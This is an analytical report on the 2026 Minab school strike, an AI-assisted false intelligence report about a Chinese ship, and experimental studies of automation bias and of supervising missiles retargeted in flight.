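| 2015–16 | A barrier and separate entrances divide the school from the base |
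| 2017 | An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth |
| 2019 | A US analyst notes the changes in a tool with no link to the target database |
| 2022 | New walls separate a medical clinic from the surrounding buildings |
| 2026 | US forces strike the school on 28 February |

The school was easy to find by other means. It had a website and used social media, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

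The official target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late. According to The Decoder, staff reviewed the building several times without updating the record. Oman Observer reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs the database, had also paid more attention to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than to Iran's navy. When the agency's data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to check them against newer imagery from a sister agency.

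Old imagery may not fully explain the mistake. According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, after the separate entrances and the play area had appeared. If so, the planners' pictures probably showed signs of a school. A reviewer who opens an image to confirm a building's position may not ask what the building is for, especially when the record already lists a use.

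A preliminary US inquiry found in March that American forces had carried out the attack, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that at least one US missile was involved, and Bloomberg's sources later put the number at two. According to the Associated Press, President Trump told reporters that he had not read the Pentagon's report and did not think the United States was responsible.

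Death counts also differ. According to DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026), the general prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156 in early April: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, an unborn child, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children, in a story carried by The Straits Times as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

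Several other figures are higher. Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths, The Intercept at least 175, and Military Times at least 168, which it attributed to UN and Iranian officials. The New Arab, citing Iranian state media, reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed. The number 168 is the total in one account and the number of children in another, so it may be mislabelled in one of them. The prosecutor's count is the most detailed, and the later totals from Bloomberg and the UN mission are close to it. But in July the Associated Press still knew of no complete list of the dead.

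### The warnings that officials bypassed

In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon's software for developing targets had contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources said that officials had ignored the warnings for "expediency" and that doing so had contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab.

A warning about a record's age is weaker evidence of an error than it seems. It marks the record as unchecked, and most unchecked records of military bases are probably still right. Suppose, with invented figures, that a list contains 1,000 records of military sites, all ten years old, and that one site in 500 becomes civilian each year. About 20 of the sites will have become civilian, but the software will show a warning for all 1,000. An officer who bypasses every warning will be right about 98% of the time and will still approve attacks on about 20 civilian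 sites.

The actual proportion of old records is unknown, but very old ones seem to have been common. The Decoder reports that target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were sometimes 10 or 20 years old. If most of the Iranian list was similarly old, the warnings would have done little to draw officers' attention to the school.

Officers short of time could have started with the warnings about old records of places that had visibly changed. The information they needed to do this existed. One of CNN's sources said that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at Minab, but that the findings never reached the database. (This may be the tool in which the analyst left the note in 2019.) The failure to connect the two systems therefore also made the warnings less useful, because an officer could see that a record was old but not that someone had already found a reason to doubt it.

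### People, stale data or over-reliance on software

The first detailed accounts attributed the error to people rather than software. In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that the people who build target lists were at fault. They said the list builders had missed changes in the satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti thought AI would be unlikely to make this error. Ihor Matviyuk, whose Ukrainian company builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that the strike was almost certainly aimed at coordinates someone had supplied. He had no inside knowledge of the case, but CNN's sources similarly said that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated DIA intelligence.

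In September, Bloomberg reported the findings of an unreleased internal Pentagon inquiry. According to a later Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, the inquiry found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an over-reliance on AI contributed to the attack. Officials said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which relays the September report. The officials also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and the administration's order to open with an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalise targets.

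The March and September accounts are compatible on the main point, because software can work as its makers intended while people expect too much of it. If Central Command staff assumed that Maven would flag a stale record, they had less reason to look for one and would have been reassured when no flag appeared. That would be an omission error caused by automation bias. Albergotti's sources were explaining where the bad data came from, not why nobody noticed it later.

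Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and said there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has an interest in this view, though it may be correct about what the Pentagon had asked it to build. After the attack became known, Palantir made new tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to a source in Bloomberg's report. This suggests the check was technically possible and the earlier software either lacked it or did it poorly.

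CNN's account is harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's. CNN reported that officials bypassed warnings the software displayed, while Bloomberg reported that staff waited for warnings from Maven. Both could be true if the warnings appeared in a program other than Maven, or if one group bypassed them early on and another later received a target with no sign of the bypass. The two problems would need different remedies. If officials knowingly skip a check, the military needs rules about who may skip it and a record of the bypass that stays with the target. If staff wrongly believe a check has happened, the military needs to tell them what the software does not examine.

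A short EconoTimes item attributes a stronger claim to Bloomberg, that Maven recommended the school site as a target. The claim deserves caution because it is second-hand. Even if it is accurate, Maven could have taken the site from the existing list, so a recommendation would not show that the software found the target. The New Indian Express, also working from Bloomberg's report, notes that nothing published so far shows that software chose the school without human involvement.

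### How a fused display hides age and origin

When a radar loses an aircraft, the aircraft's track soon disappears from the screen, but a building's record stays in a database until somebody changes it. If a display puts both on the same map, a position measured two seconds ago and a label entered ten years ago can look equally current. A language model can make this worse by summarizing an old document in the present tense. The press accounts don't describe how Maven shows the age of a record, so it is unclear how much of this applied at Minab.

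Fusion can also make one piece of evidence look like several. Suppose a reviewer sees three items that identify a building as military: a database label, a caption on a satellite image and a summary of intelligence documents. Each item is five times as likely to appear if the building is military as if it is not, and the reviewer starts with even odds. If the three items are independent, the odds become 5 × 5 × 5, or 125 to 1, and the probability that the building is military is about 99%. If the caption and the summary copied the database label, the odds are only 5 to 1 and the probability is about 83%.

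The reviewer sees the same three items in both cases. On the Royal Majesty, the autopilot compared two positions that both came from the same compass and speed sensor, so their agreement did not confirm the ship's position. An intelligence platform has many more sources, so a supervisor has more trouble working out which of them share an origin. She needs to know where each item came from and when somebody last checked it against the building. Designers leave out these details partly because a simpler display saves time on most targets.

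### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military during the war. The report falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

Information about the ship's cargo manifest came from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii, and a special operations analyst entered it into a chatbot. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

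Military officials believed the report and acted on it. According to Report.az's *AI-generated report nearly triggered US operation on Chinese ship* (2026), four of CNN's sources said the military had moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. One source said the report had "almost started a war". Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, found that AI had helped to produce it and discovered the mistake about the cargo.

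The analyst may have shown automation bias by accepting the chatbot's answer without checking it, but the officials who received the report apparently did not know that they were relying on automated output. They trusted the standard format, which normally meant that a trained person had weighed the evidence. The second use of AI removed the clue that might have made them cautious. Telling them to be sceptical of AI would have helped little unless they also knew that AI was involved.

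The accounts of CNN's story do not explain what made officials look again. They may have been doing a routine check of the sources before boarding a foreign ship, which would mean a normal safeguard worked, though very late, or the military may have been lucky that somebody happened to be curious. CNN could not find out what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that a former senior official told the network the government's tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones.

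The story comes entirely from unnamed sources who spoke to one news organisation, CNN. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The number of sources makes it likely that the operation was real, but the claim that it nearly caused a war is one person's judgment. A boarding party would probably have found the true cargo, and whether shots followed would have depended on how the Chinese crew and government reacted.

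### Official findings by late October 2026

The Pentagon had not published its Minab inquiry by 23 October 2026, when EconoTimes described AI's role as unresolved. Officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months and that senior Pentagon officials meant to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the inquiry was still under way. According to The Straits Times, a House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft contains similar language.

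Hindustan Times reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd. The finding is not binding.

Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate Minab and the Chinese ship. Their letter is weak evidence about what happened because it cites public reports. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released does not independently establish the failures. Inspectors general could establish them if they got the unrestricted access the senators requested, since they could then check the records of who saw which warning and what the chatbot wrote.

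### Would faster tools improve the review?

The Minab strike is a good argument for more automation. Albergotti argues that a closer look at the satellite images, or even an internet search, could have prevented it, and that AI can take in far more information than the people who maintain target lists. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want software to compare every target with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. This check would be fairly independent, because commercial maps are not copied from the Pentagon's database. It would also be easy to run on the whole list every night.

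Such a check could miss a real school or wrongly flag a military base, because maps contain errors and an enemy who knew about the check could register a false school at a real base. A match should therefore prompt a person to look at the site rather than remove it from the list automatically. Image recognition also makes errors, and Military Times, citing Defense Department data, puts Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60%. That figure probably matters more for camouflaged vehicles than for a large building, but it is a reason not to let the software clear a site by itself.

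A more serious objection is that commanders may use the time they save to attack more targets. Suppose preparing a strike takes four hours, including 30 minutes of checking, and software cuts everything else to five minutes. Checking then grows from an eighth of the preparation time to six-sevenths. A commander could use the saved hours to check each target much more thoroughly, but one who wants more strikes per day will be tempted to shorten the checking, because it is now the main delay. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, warned of the risk of "short-circuiting critical human review".

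Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, accepts that Western militaries cannot both keep their present form of oversight and select targets at machine speed. He wants allied governments to agree in advance which judgments people should make, and to use the same technology to improve the review. He also distinguishes whether a strike is lawful from whether it is wise. No fixed rule determines whether a strike is wise, since a lawful one can still turn an ally or a local population against the attacker. If he is right, software that drafts a legal justification leaves this harder question unanswered, and a busy commander might not notice.

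Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The strike on the school in Minab supports their warning. If Cooper's description applies to that strike, a person approved it, and David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, also believes that a human made the final decision. The approval did not prevent the strike because the person giving it apparently had no sign that the building was a school.

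A log of approvals would be weak evidence for the same reason. If an officer approved all 1,000 targets on a list, the log would be the same whether the list was perfect or the officer had stopped reading it. To tell the difference, the military could put known errors into exercises and count how many the reviewers catch with the time and displays they would have in a war.

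## Experiments on following and rejecting automated advice

Since the 1990s, psychologists have put deliberate errors into automated advice and counted how many people catch them. In one early study, students followed about two-thirds of a computer aid's wrong instructions, although they knew the gauges beside it were always right. In a 2026 study, West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice about half as often as civilians of similar age and education. These experiments are good evidence that people follow bad advice they could have checked, but much weaker evidence of how often a crew in combat would do so or of whether military training helps.

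### Students with an imperfect aid

In *Automation*, her final report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates on a simplified flying task. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press the right button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge went into its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The others had only the map and gauges.

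Each student faced 100 events over eight trials of about eight minutes. The aid failed to announce six of the events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters had told the students who had the aid that it could make mistakes and that the other instruments were always accurate.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed, out of 6 unannounced events | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
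| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 (94%) | 71.85 (82%) |
| Total score out of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The omission errors are more informative than the commission errors. Both groups faced the same six events without a prompt, so the aided students missed more of them only because they had come to expect prompts. Only one aided student avoided commission errors entirely by rejecting all six wrong instructions, while 23% followed all six.

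The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was about 94%. Telling them the true figure would therefore not have helped, and might have made them check even less.

The joystick task may have left the aided students too little attention for the gauges. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that complacency appears under these conditions. But if the students had shifted their attention to the joystick, one would expect them to do better with it, and they did not do significantly better. In Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), Skitka suggested that people may treat a computer as another member of a group, and people work less hard in a group than alone. The joystick result fits this explanation a little better, though an experiment of this size could have missed a small improvement.

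The aid still raised the students' total score. It prevented about 11 errors per student on the 88 ordinary events and added about six on the other 12. It was therefore worth having unless an error on one of those 12 did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an error on an ordinary event. In air defence the ratio could be far higher if bad advice leads to the loss of an airliner and ordinary errors only to a delay, or lower if the ordinary errors include missed attacks.

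### Pilots and a fire that did not exist

Professional pilots also followed false alerts. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which show flight information on computer screens. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire.

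Almost all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

The pilots knew the rule that should have stopped them from shutting down the engine but did not apply it, so another lecture on the rule would probably have changed little. Shutting down one of a 747's four engines might look like a sensible precaution, because ignoring a real fire could destroy the aircraft, but the pilots did not defend their decision this way.

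Aviation Today also reports a study by other researchers in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists. Both groups presumably had the same reasons to be cautious, so caution alone does not explain the difference.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots explaining their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. This makes it hard to learn from interviews why someone followed a false alert. A pilot may never have looked at the other indicators, may have looked and dismissed them, or may have looked without taking them in. In each case, if he falsely remembers a second sign of fire, he will say that he checked and that the evidence agreed.

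False memories also affect accident inquiries. On the Vincennes, several operators remembered a military IFF reply that the ship's main computer never recorded from the airliner. The pilots' false memories make it easier to believe that such witnesses were honest but mistaken, and they show why the ship's data tapes were better evidence than the crew's recollections.

### Nine thousand people and a picture of an aircraft

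Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied military identification with a much larger and less specialised group, surveying about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only people in cities.

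Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or to an adversary's. The clues were the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with no time limit and immediate feedback, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft. The pictures in the easier rounds partly hid some of the features, and those in the harder rounds hid a feature completely.

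In most rounds, respondents then received advice and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied three things about the advice:

- It came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst.
- The adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained.
- The advice was right or wrong.

In a ninth condition, respondents received no advice and could not revise their answer.

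People changed 23% of the answers they had a chance to change. After AI advice, they switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds and 1.7 points more often when they read that the AI had been extensively tested. They followed a well-tested human more often than a well-tested AI, but preferred the AI when both advisers were still in training.

The best-known result is that people's responses to AI advice varied with how much they already knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into a single index. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On their account, complete novices distrust AI, people with a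 little knowledge trust it too much, and people who know more trust it about as much as they should.

The curve shows how often people switched, but not how often they were right to switch. Someone who changes a wrong answer to a right one counts the same as someone who does the reverse. The 16% switching rate at the highest index scores could therefore reflect either good calibration or overconfidence among people who know about AI. That estimate also rests on few people, since three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index that reached 0.86.

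The respondents were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five (53%) during practice, when guessing would give 50%. A person who does barely better than guessing has good reason to accept advice from a system that has supposedly been tested extensively. The respondents could not have known that the experimenters had made the advice right or wrong at random.

### The same test at West Point

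In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the test to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, because the pictures in those rounds contained enough information to check the advice.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians | Rounds in the calculation |
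| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed wrong advice, raw rate | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | Right and wrong advice |
| Followed wrong advice, adjusted rate | 8.3% | 18.2% | Wrong advice only |
| Rejected correct advice, raw rate | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | Right and wrong advice |

The adjusted rates are about twice the raw ones, mainly because the raw rates include rounds with correct advice, in which nobody could follow wrong advice. If half of the advice was wrong, the cadets made 20 errors in about 258 rounds with wrong advice, or 7.8%, and the civilians made 143 in about 796, or 18.0%. These figures are close to the adjusted rates of 8.3% and 18.2%, so the statistical adjustments for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI changed little.

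The adjusted rates are more useful because the raw rates depend on how often the experimenters made the advice wrong. If only 1% of the advice had been wrong and the cadets had behaved the same way, their raw rate would have been below 0.1%. The adjusted rates are uncertain, but their 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians, do not overlap.

### Did people really reject so much good advice?

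The figures for rejecting correct advice look alarming, but they are less believable when expressed as a share of the correct advice alone. If half of the advice was correct, both groups rejected about 90% of the correct advice.

A likely explanation is that the totals include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, although Kahn and colleagues describe selecting rounds in which it contradicted that answer. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice. If all rounds with AI advice were counted, the expected totals would be 1,560 for the civilians and 524 for the cadets, close to the reported 1,592 and 516. A cadet who correctly identified an aircraft, heard the AI agree and kept her answer would then count as having rejected correct advice, because the researchers defined following advice as switching to it.

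This could change the comparison between the groups. If first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice (77% for cadets and 52% for civilians), about 200 of the cadets' 229 "rejections" and about 410 of the civilians' 718 would be simple agreement. Cadets would then have rejected about half of the correct advice that contradicted them, and civilians about four-fifths. Small changes in the assumptions would change these results a lot, so this reconstruction can't show that cadets were less averse. But it does mean that the nearly identical figures of 44.4% and 45.1% are poor evidence that the two groups were equally averse.

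The same overlap does not explain why the cadets followed wrong advice less often. Only someone whose first answer is right can switch to a wrong one. The cadets were probably right more often at first, so they had more chances to be misled, yet they made fewer of these errors.

Even without the counting problem, keeping one's own answer is only a proxy for algorithm aversion, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. A person may keep her answer because she distrusts the AI or because she is sure of what she saw. Being sure is a good reason, and it would apply equally to advice from a human.

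### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI help explain the cadets' result, but say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology and decision-making, and its curriculum includes AI.

Their best evidence for this is how the cadets responded to the description of the adviser. The cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still being tested. The civilians' rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. The cadets adjusted their trust to what they had been told about reliability, as training in calibrated trust should teach people to do. They were also more doubtful than the civilians about AI in general. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while more civilians agreed than disagreed.

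The main rival explanation is skill, because cadets got 77% of the practice answers right and civilians only 52%. Suppose that both groups believe the AI is right 80% of the time, and that its errors are independent of their own. When the AI disagrees with a person's first answer, the probability that the person is right is

P(person right | disagreement) = 0.2p / (0.2p + 0.8(1 − p)),

where p is the person's usual accuracy. For a typical civilian, with p = 0.52, this is 21%, so switching makes sense. For a typical cadet, with p = 0.77, it is 46%, which is nearly a toss-up. The cadet would therefore have much less reason to switch, even though the two trust the AI equally.

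Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores in their model, and the difference between the groups remained. In the larger survey, each additional correct practice answer was associated with a drop of only about one percentage point in switching after AI advice, which is too small to explain the ten-point gap between cadets and civilians. However, five questions measure skill only crudely, so the adjustment probably did not remove all of the effect of skill.

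The groups differed in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries, and the model did not adjust for country. West Point selects its students, so the cadets may have been more careful or better at recognising shapes before they arrived. Cadets also have a professional reason to take aircraft identification seriously. The course director invited 529 cadets, but fewer than half completed the survey, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest.

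The cadets also took their survey in 2025, three years after the civilians, by which time many students had seen chatbots give confident but false answers. Kahn and colleagues reply that the task does not depend on technical knowledge and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. But they accept that greater exposure to AI tools partly explains the cadets' higher scores on the AI background index. The same exposure could also have made the cadets more careful about AI advice.

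AI background had no clear effect on how often people followed wrong advice once the model accounted for whether they were cadets, which suggests that learning about AI was not the main cause. Some other part of military training, such as practice in making decisions under pressure, could still be the cause. A better test would randomly assign some cadets to receive the relevant training first. Even testing the same cadets on arrival and again before graduation would help separate the effect of West Point's teaching from that of its admissions.

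The experiment also did not measure omission errors, in which people miss something because the system did not alert them. The cadets always received advice before they could revise an answer. If officials' accounts of the Minab strike are right, some staff expected the targeting software to flag old intelligence and took the lack of a warning to mean the intelligence was current. A cadet who is good at rejecting a wrong label might still make that mistake, as many of the students in Skitka's experiment did.

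### Expertise, effort and accountability

Studies disagree about whether experts are less prone to automation bias, as they should be if training helps. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 37 studies of people using AI to analyse data and make decisions. Even among studies in which the AI suggested one answer for a person to accept or reject, some found automation bias in domain experts and others did not.

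Part of the disagreement may come from treating expertise as one thing. Ziadeh and Knoche distinguish knowledge of the subject, of data analysis and of AI. A doctor can often judge a recommendation from the patient's data without knowing how the software works. The civilians in the aircraft survey could not judge advice this way, because most could barely identify the aircraft. An experienced air-defence operator knows what an attacking missile's track looks like but may not know which data the software used to label it, so her expertise would help her catch only some errors.

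An explanation of a recommendation can help a user decide whether to accept it, but it takes time to read. According to Ziadeh and Knoche, overloaded users either accept the AI's answer to avoid the effort or stop using the AI, and researchers do not yet know why users respond one way rather than the other. Users who have adjusted a system themselves may also trust its output too much because they mistake it for their own judgment.

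The results on accountability give little support to the idea that stricter rules would solve the problem. In the study of pilots, Mosier and colleagues varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance, and this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern only afterwards and had not controlled which pilots felt accountable, so careful pilots may both feel accountable and check more, without one causing the other.

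The West Point experiment provides little evidence about the effect of incentives. The cadets earned a small bonus, 0.1% of the points in their course, for completing the survey regardless of their answers, and they faced no penalty for a wrong identification.

### From a picture to a console

Choosing between friend and enemy with seven seconds to look at an incomplete picture resembles part of an air-defence operator's job. Unlike in real cases, the researchers knew the right answer to every question and could randomly change one feature at a time. The experiments can therefore show, for example, that people rely more on advice when the picture is harder to read. There is no obvious reason to expect this to reverse in combat.

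The rates are much harder to transfer because people in the aircraft experiments committed to their own answer before they saw the AI's, while console operators usually see the software's label from the start. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile before forming any view of their own. An operator in that position may look mainly for evidence that fits the label, so the experiments could underestimate automation bias in real operations.

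The advice was also unrealistically unreliable. Half of it was wrong, whereas a crew may work for months with a system that is nearly always right. A medical review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Ten rounds in a survey of about 12 minutes cannot reproduce the trust that people develop through long experience with a reliable system.

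Other differences could lower the error rate in real operations. A real operator has colleagues, other sensors and sometimes a radio, while the survey respondents had only the picture. She also knows that people may die if she is wrong. The pilots' experiment was closer to real work because they had five other indicators and a familiar job, and nearly all of them still acted on the false alert. But one scenario cannot show how they would respond to other alerts, and the simulated fire put nobody in danger.

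In all these experiments, the supervisor only has to decide whether to accept the advice. A supervisor who redirects a missile in flight must also choose where to send it.

A more realistic experiment would use trained operators, show them the system's label first and make that label right nearly all the time. But if the system were wrong once in 1,000 tracks, each operator would have to assess about 20,000 tracks to encounter 20 errors, which would take about 56 hours of continuous work at ten seconds a track. Researchers can save time by planting more errors, but the operators may then notice that the system is unreliable and start checking it more carefully than they would on a real watch.

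## Experiments on retargeting missiles in flight

When missiles can change targets after launch, their supervisor has to decide which one to divert and whether to trust the software's advice. In a simulation with 42 US Navy personnel, performance fell when one person supervised 16 missiles instead of 8 or 12. In a later, much smaller experiment with simulated drones, people scored best when the software fired unless they vetoed the shot, but they also mistakenly let it destroy more friendly targets.

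### The choice after launch

Older versions of the Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile, could fly only to the target set before launch. The newer Tactical Tomahawk can receive new coordinates in flight. Cummings reports in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* that ships can fire it at targets more than 1,000 miles away. At roughly 550 miles an hour, a 1,000-mile flight takes nearly two hours, long enough for a more important target to appear.

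When a new target appears, the supervisor first has to find the missiles that can still reach it. Each needs enough fuel and a suitable warhead, and must be close enough to arrive in time. She then has to decide which original target to give up. Her options shrink while she decides, because every missile is burning fuel and some are about to hit their original targets.

*The tactical Tomahawk conundrum* explains why displays for controlling the missile in flight were hard to design. Designers usually start by studying the people who already do a job, but the existing Tomahawk had no in-flight controllers. LoPresto, Pollack and colleagues, in *Operator Support Concepts for Tomahawk Strike Management*, describe how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built early prototypes of the displays, partly to get reactions from possible users.

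Cummings used a simulator with two screens. One showed the missiles and targets on a map, with a time bar for launch, impact and remaining fuel. The other had a chat box for messages and a "decision matrix", a table of the missiles that could still change targets and the options for each. Jones and Guerlain tested the matrix in a separate study, *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions* (2004).

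### When the top-ranked missile is the wrong one

Software could also rank the missiles, but the ranking would reflect only the factors its designers thought to include. Clare, Cummings and colleagues note in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* that planning algorithms for unmanned vehicles typically consider only variables that designers chose in advance and gave fixed weights.

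In an invented example, a mobile rocket launcher appears while three missiles are in flight. Destroying it is worth 10 points. The software scores each missile as

score = 10 × chance that the launcher is still there − value of the original target.

| Missile | Arrives in | Chance launcher is still there | Listed value of original target | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 minutes | 80% | 2 | 6 |
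| B | 14 minutes | 70% | 2 | 5 |
| C | 8 minutes | 85% | 2 | Excluded (wrong warhead) |

The software recommends diverting A. But the supervisor has just read a message that friendly aircraft will soon fly past A's original target, an air-defence radar. Destroying the radar is now worth 9 points, and no other missile can reach it in time. Diverting A would score 8 − 9 = −1, so B is the right choice.

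She could check every number in the table and find nothing wrong. If she accepts A, she still makes an error of redirection, because she has taken "best on these criteria" to mean "best overall".

She may be unsure whether the message is still current. If it is out of date, A scores 6 and B scores 5. If it is current, A scores −1 and B still scores 5. If p is the probability that the message is current, A's expected score is 6 − 7p, so B is better whenever p is above 1/7, or about 14%. With these values, she should overrule the software even if she thinks the message is probably out of date.

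### Eight, twelve or sixteen missiles

Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain used the simulator to test how many missiles one person could supervise. Each person supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles, and new targets appeared every two or four minutes. Each combination had 13 or 14 people. The main measure was a score based on how quickly and accurately people made decisions.

Operators performed significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, at both tempos. The missiles flew themselves, so the limit came from planning and monitoring alone. Air traffic controllers' performance declined similarly at about the same number of aircraft. Cummings and colleagues warn that the results are narrow and do not apply to every kind of military network.

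The experiment did not test 13, 14 or 15 missiles, so the decline could begin anywhere in that range. Cummings and Guerlain also proposed a limit based on time, where performance falls once a controller is busy more than about 70% of the time. This limit should apply to other systems better than a missile count, because eight missiles that need constant changes can be more work than 16 that need none. However, if only busy time mattered, controllers should have managed fewer missiles when new targets arrived twice as often. The decline appeared at 16 missiles in both conditions, although the experiment tested only three widely spaced loads and could easily have missed a small shift.

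The effect on the controllers' situation awareness is less certain. Cummings and colleagues report that situation awareness also fell significantly at 16 missiles. In her paper on instant messaging, Cummings measured it by asking the controllers questions through the chat box and marking their answers. She reports no significant differences between workload levels and suspects that the measure was not sensitive enough. The different conclusions may come from different analyses of the same experiment.

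### Answering messages before moving missiles

Cummings had not expected the chat box to delay retargeting. It displayed questions such as how many missiles would have hit their targets by 07:30. She had told the controllers repeatedly that retargeting came first and that answering these questions was their least important task, but many answered all of them before dealing with an urgent retargeting problem.

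Cummings classed controllers as "chatty" if they were still answering a message ten seconds after learning that a missile needed a new target. Chatty controllers had lower performance scores, but the correlation was modest (−0.29) and accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. It also does not show that chatting caused the lower scores, since a controller who found retargeting difficult might have turned to the easier task.

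The evidence is probably weaker than the reported p-value of 0.008 suggests. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real relationship. A correlation of this size would need about 82 observations to produce a p-value of 0.008, but the experiment had only 42 people. The analysis seems to have treated each person's two sessions as independent observations. With 42 independent people, the p-value would be about 0.06. Cummings calls the analysis exploratory.

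Ignoring the chat box would also be unsafe. Navy ships relied heavily on chat during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the supervisor in the invented example learned about the friendly aircraft from a message. She has to read enough of each message to know whether it affects the missile she is about to divert.

### Recommendations and automatic firing

Cummings also studied how much of these decisions software should make. Cummings and Sylvain Bruni worked on displays for matching missiles to missions. One display listed the details of each missile and mission and did only simple filtering. Another summarised them graphically and used a search algorithm to narrow down the choices. In preliminary results, military users said the detailed display was too much work, but the graphical one did not show enough for them to understand the problem fully. Users of the graphical display would have trouble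 working out why one missile ranked above another.

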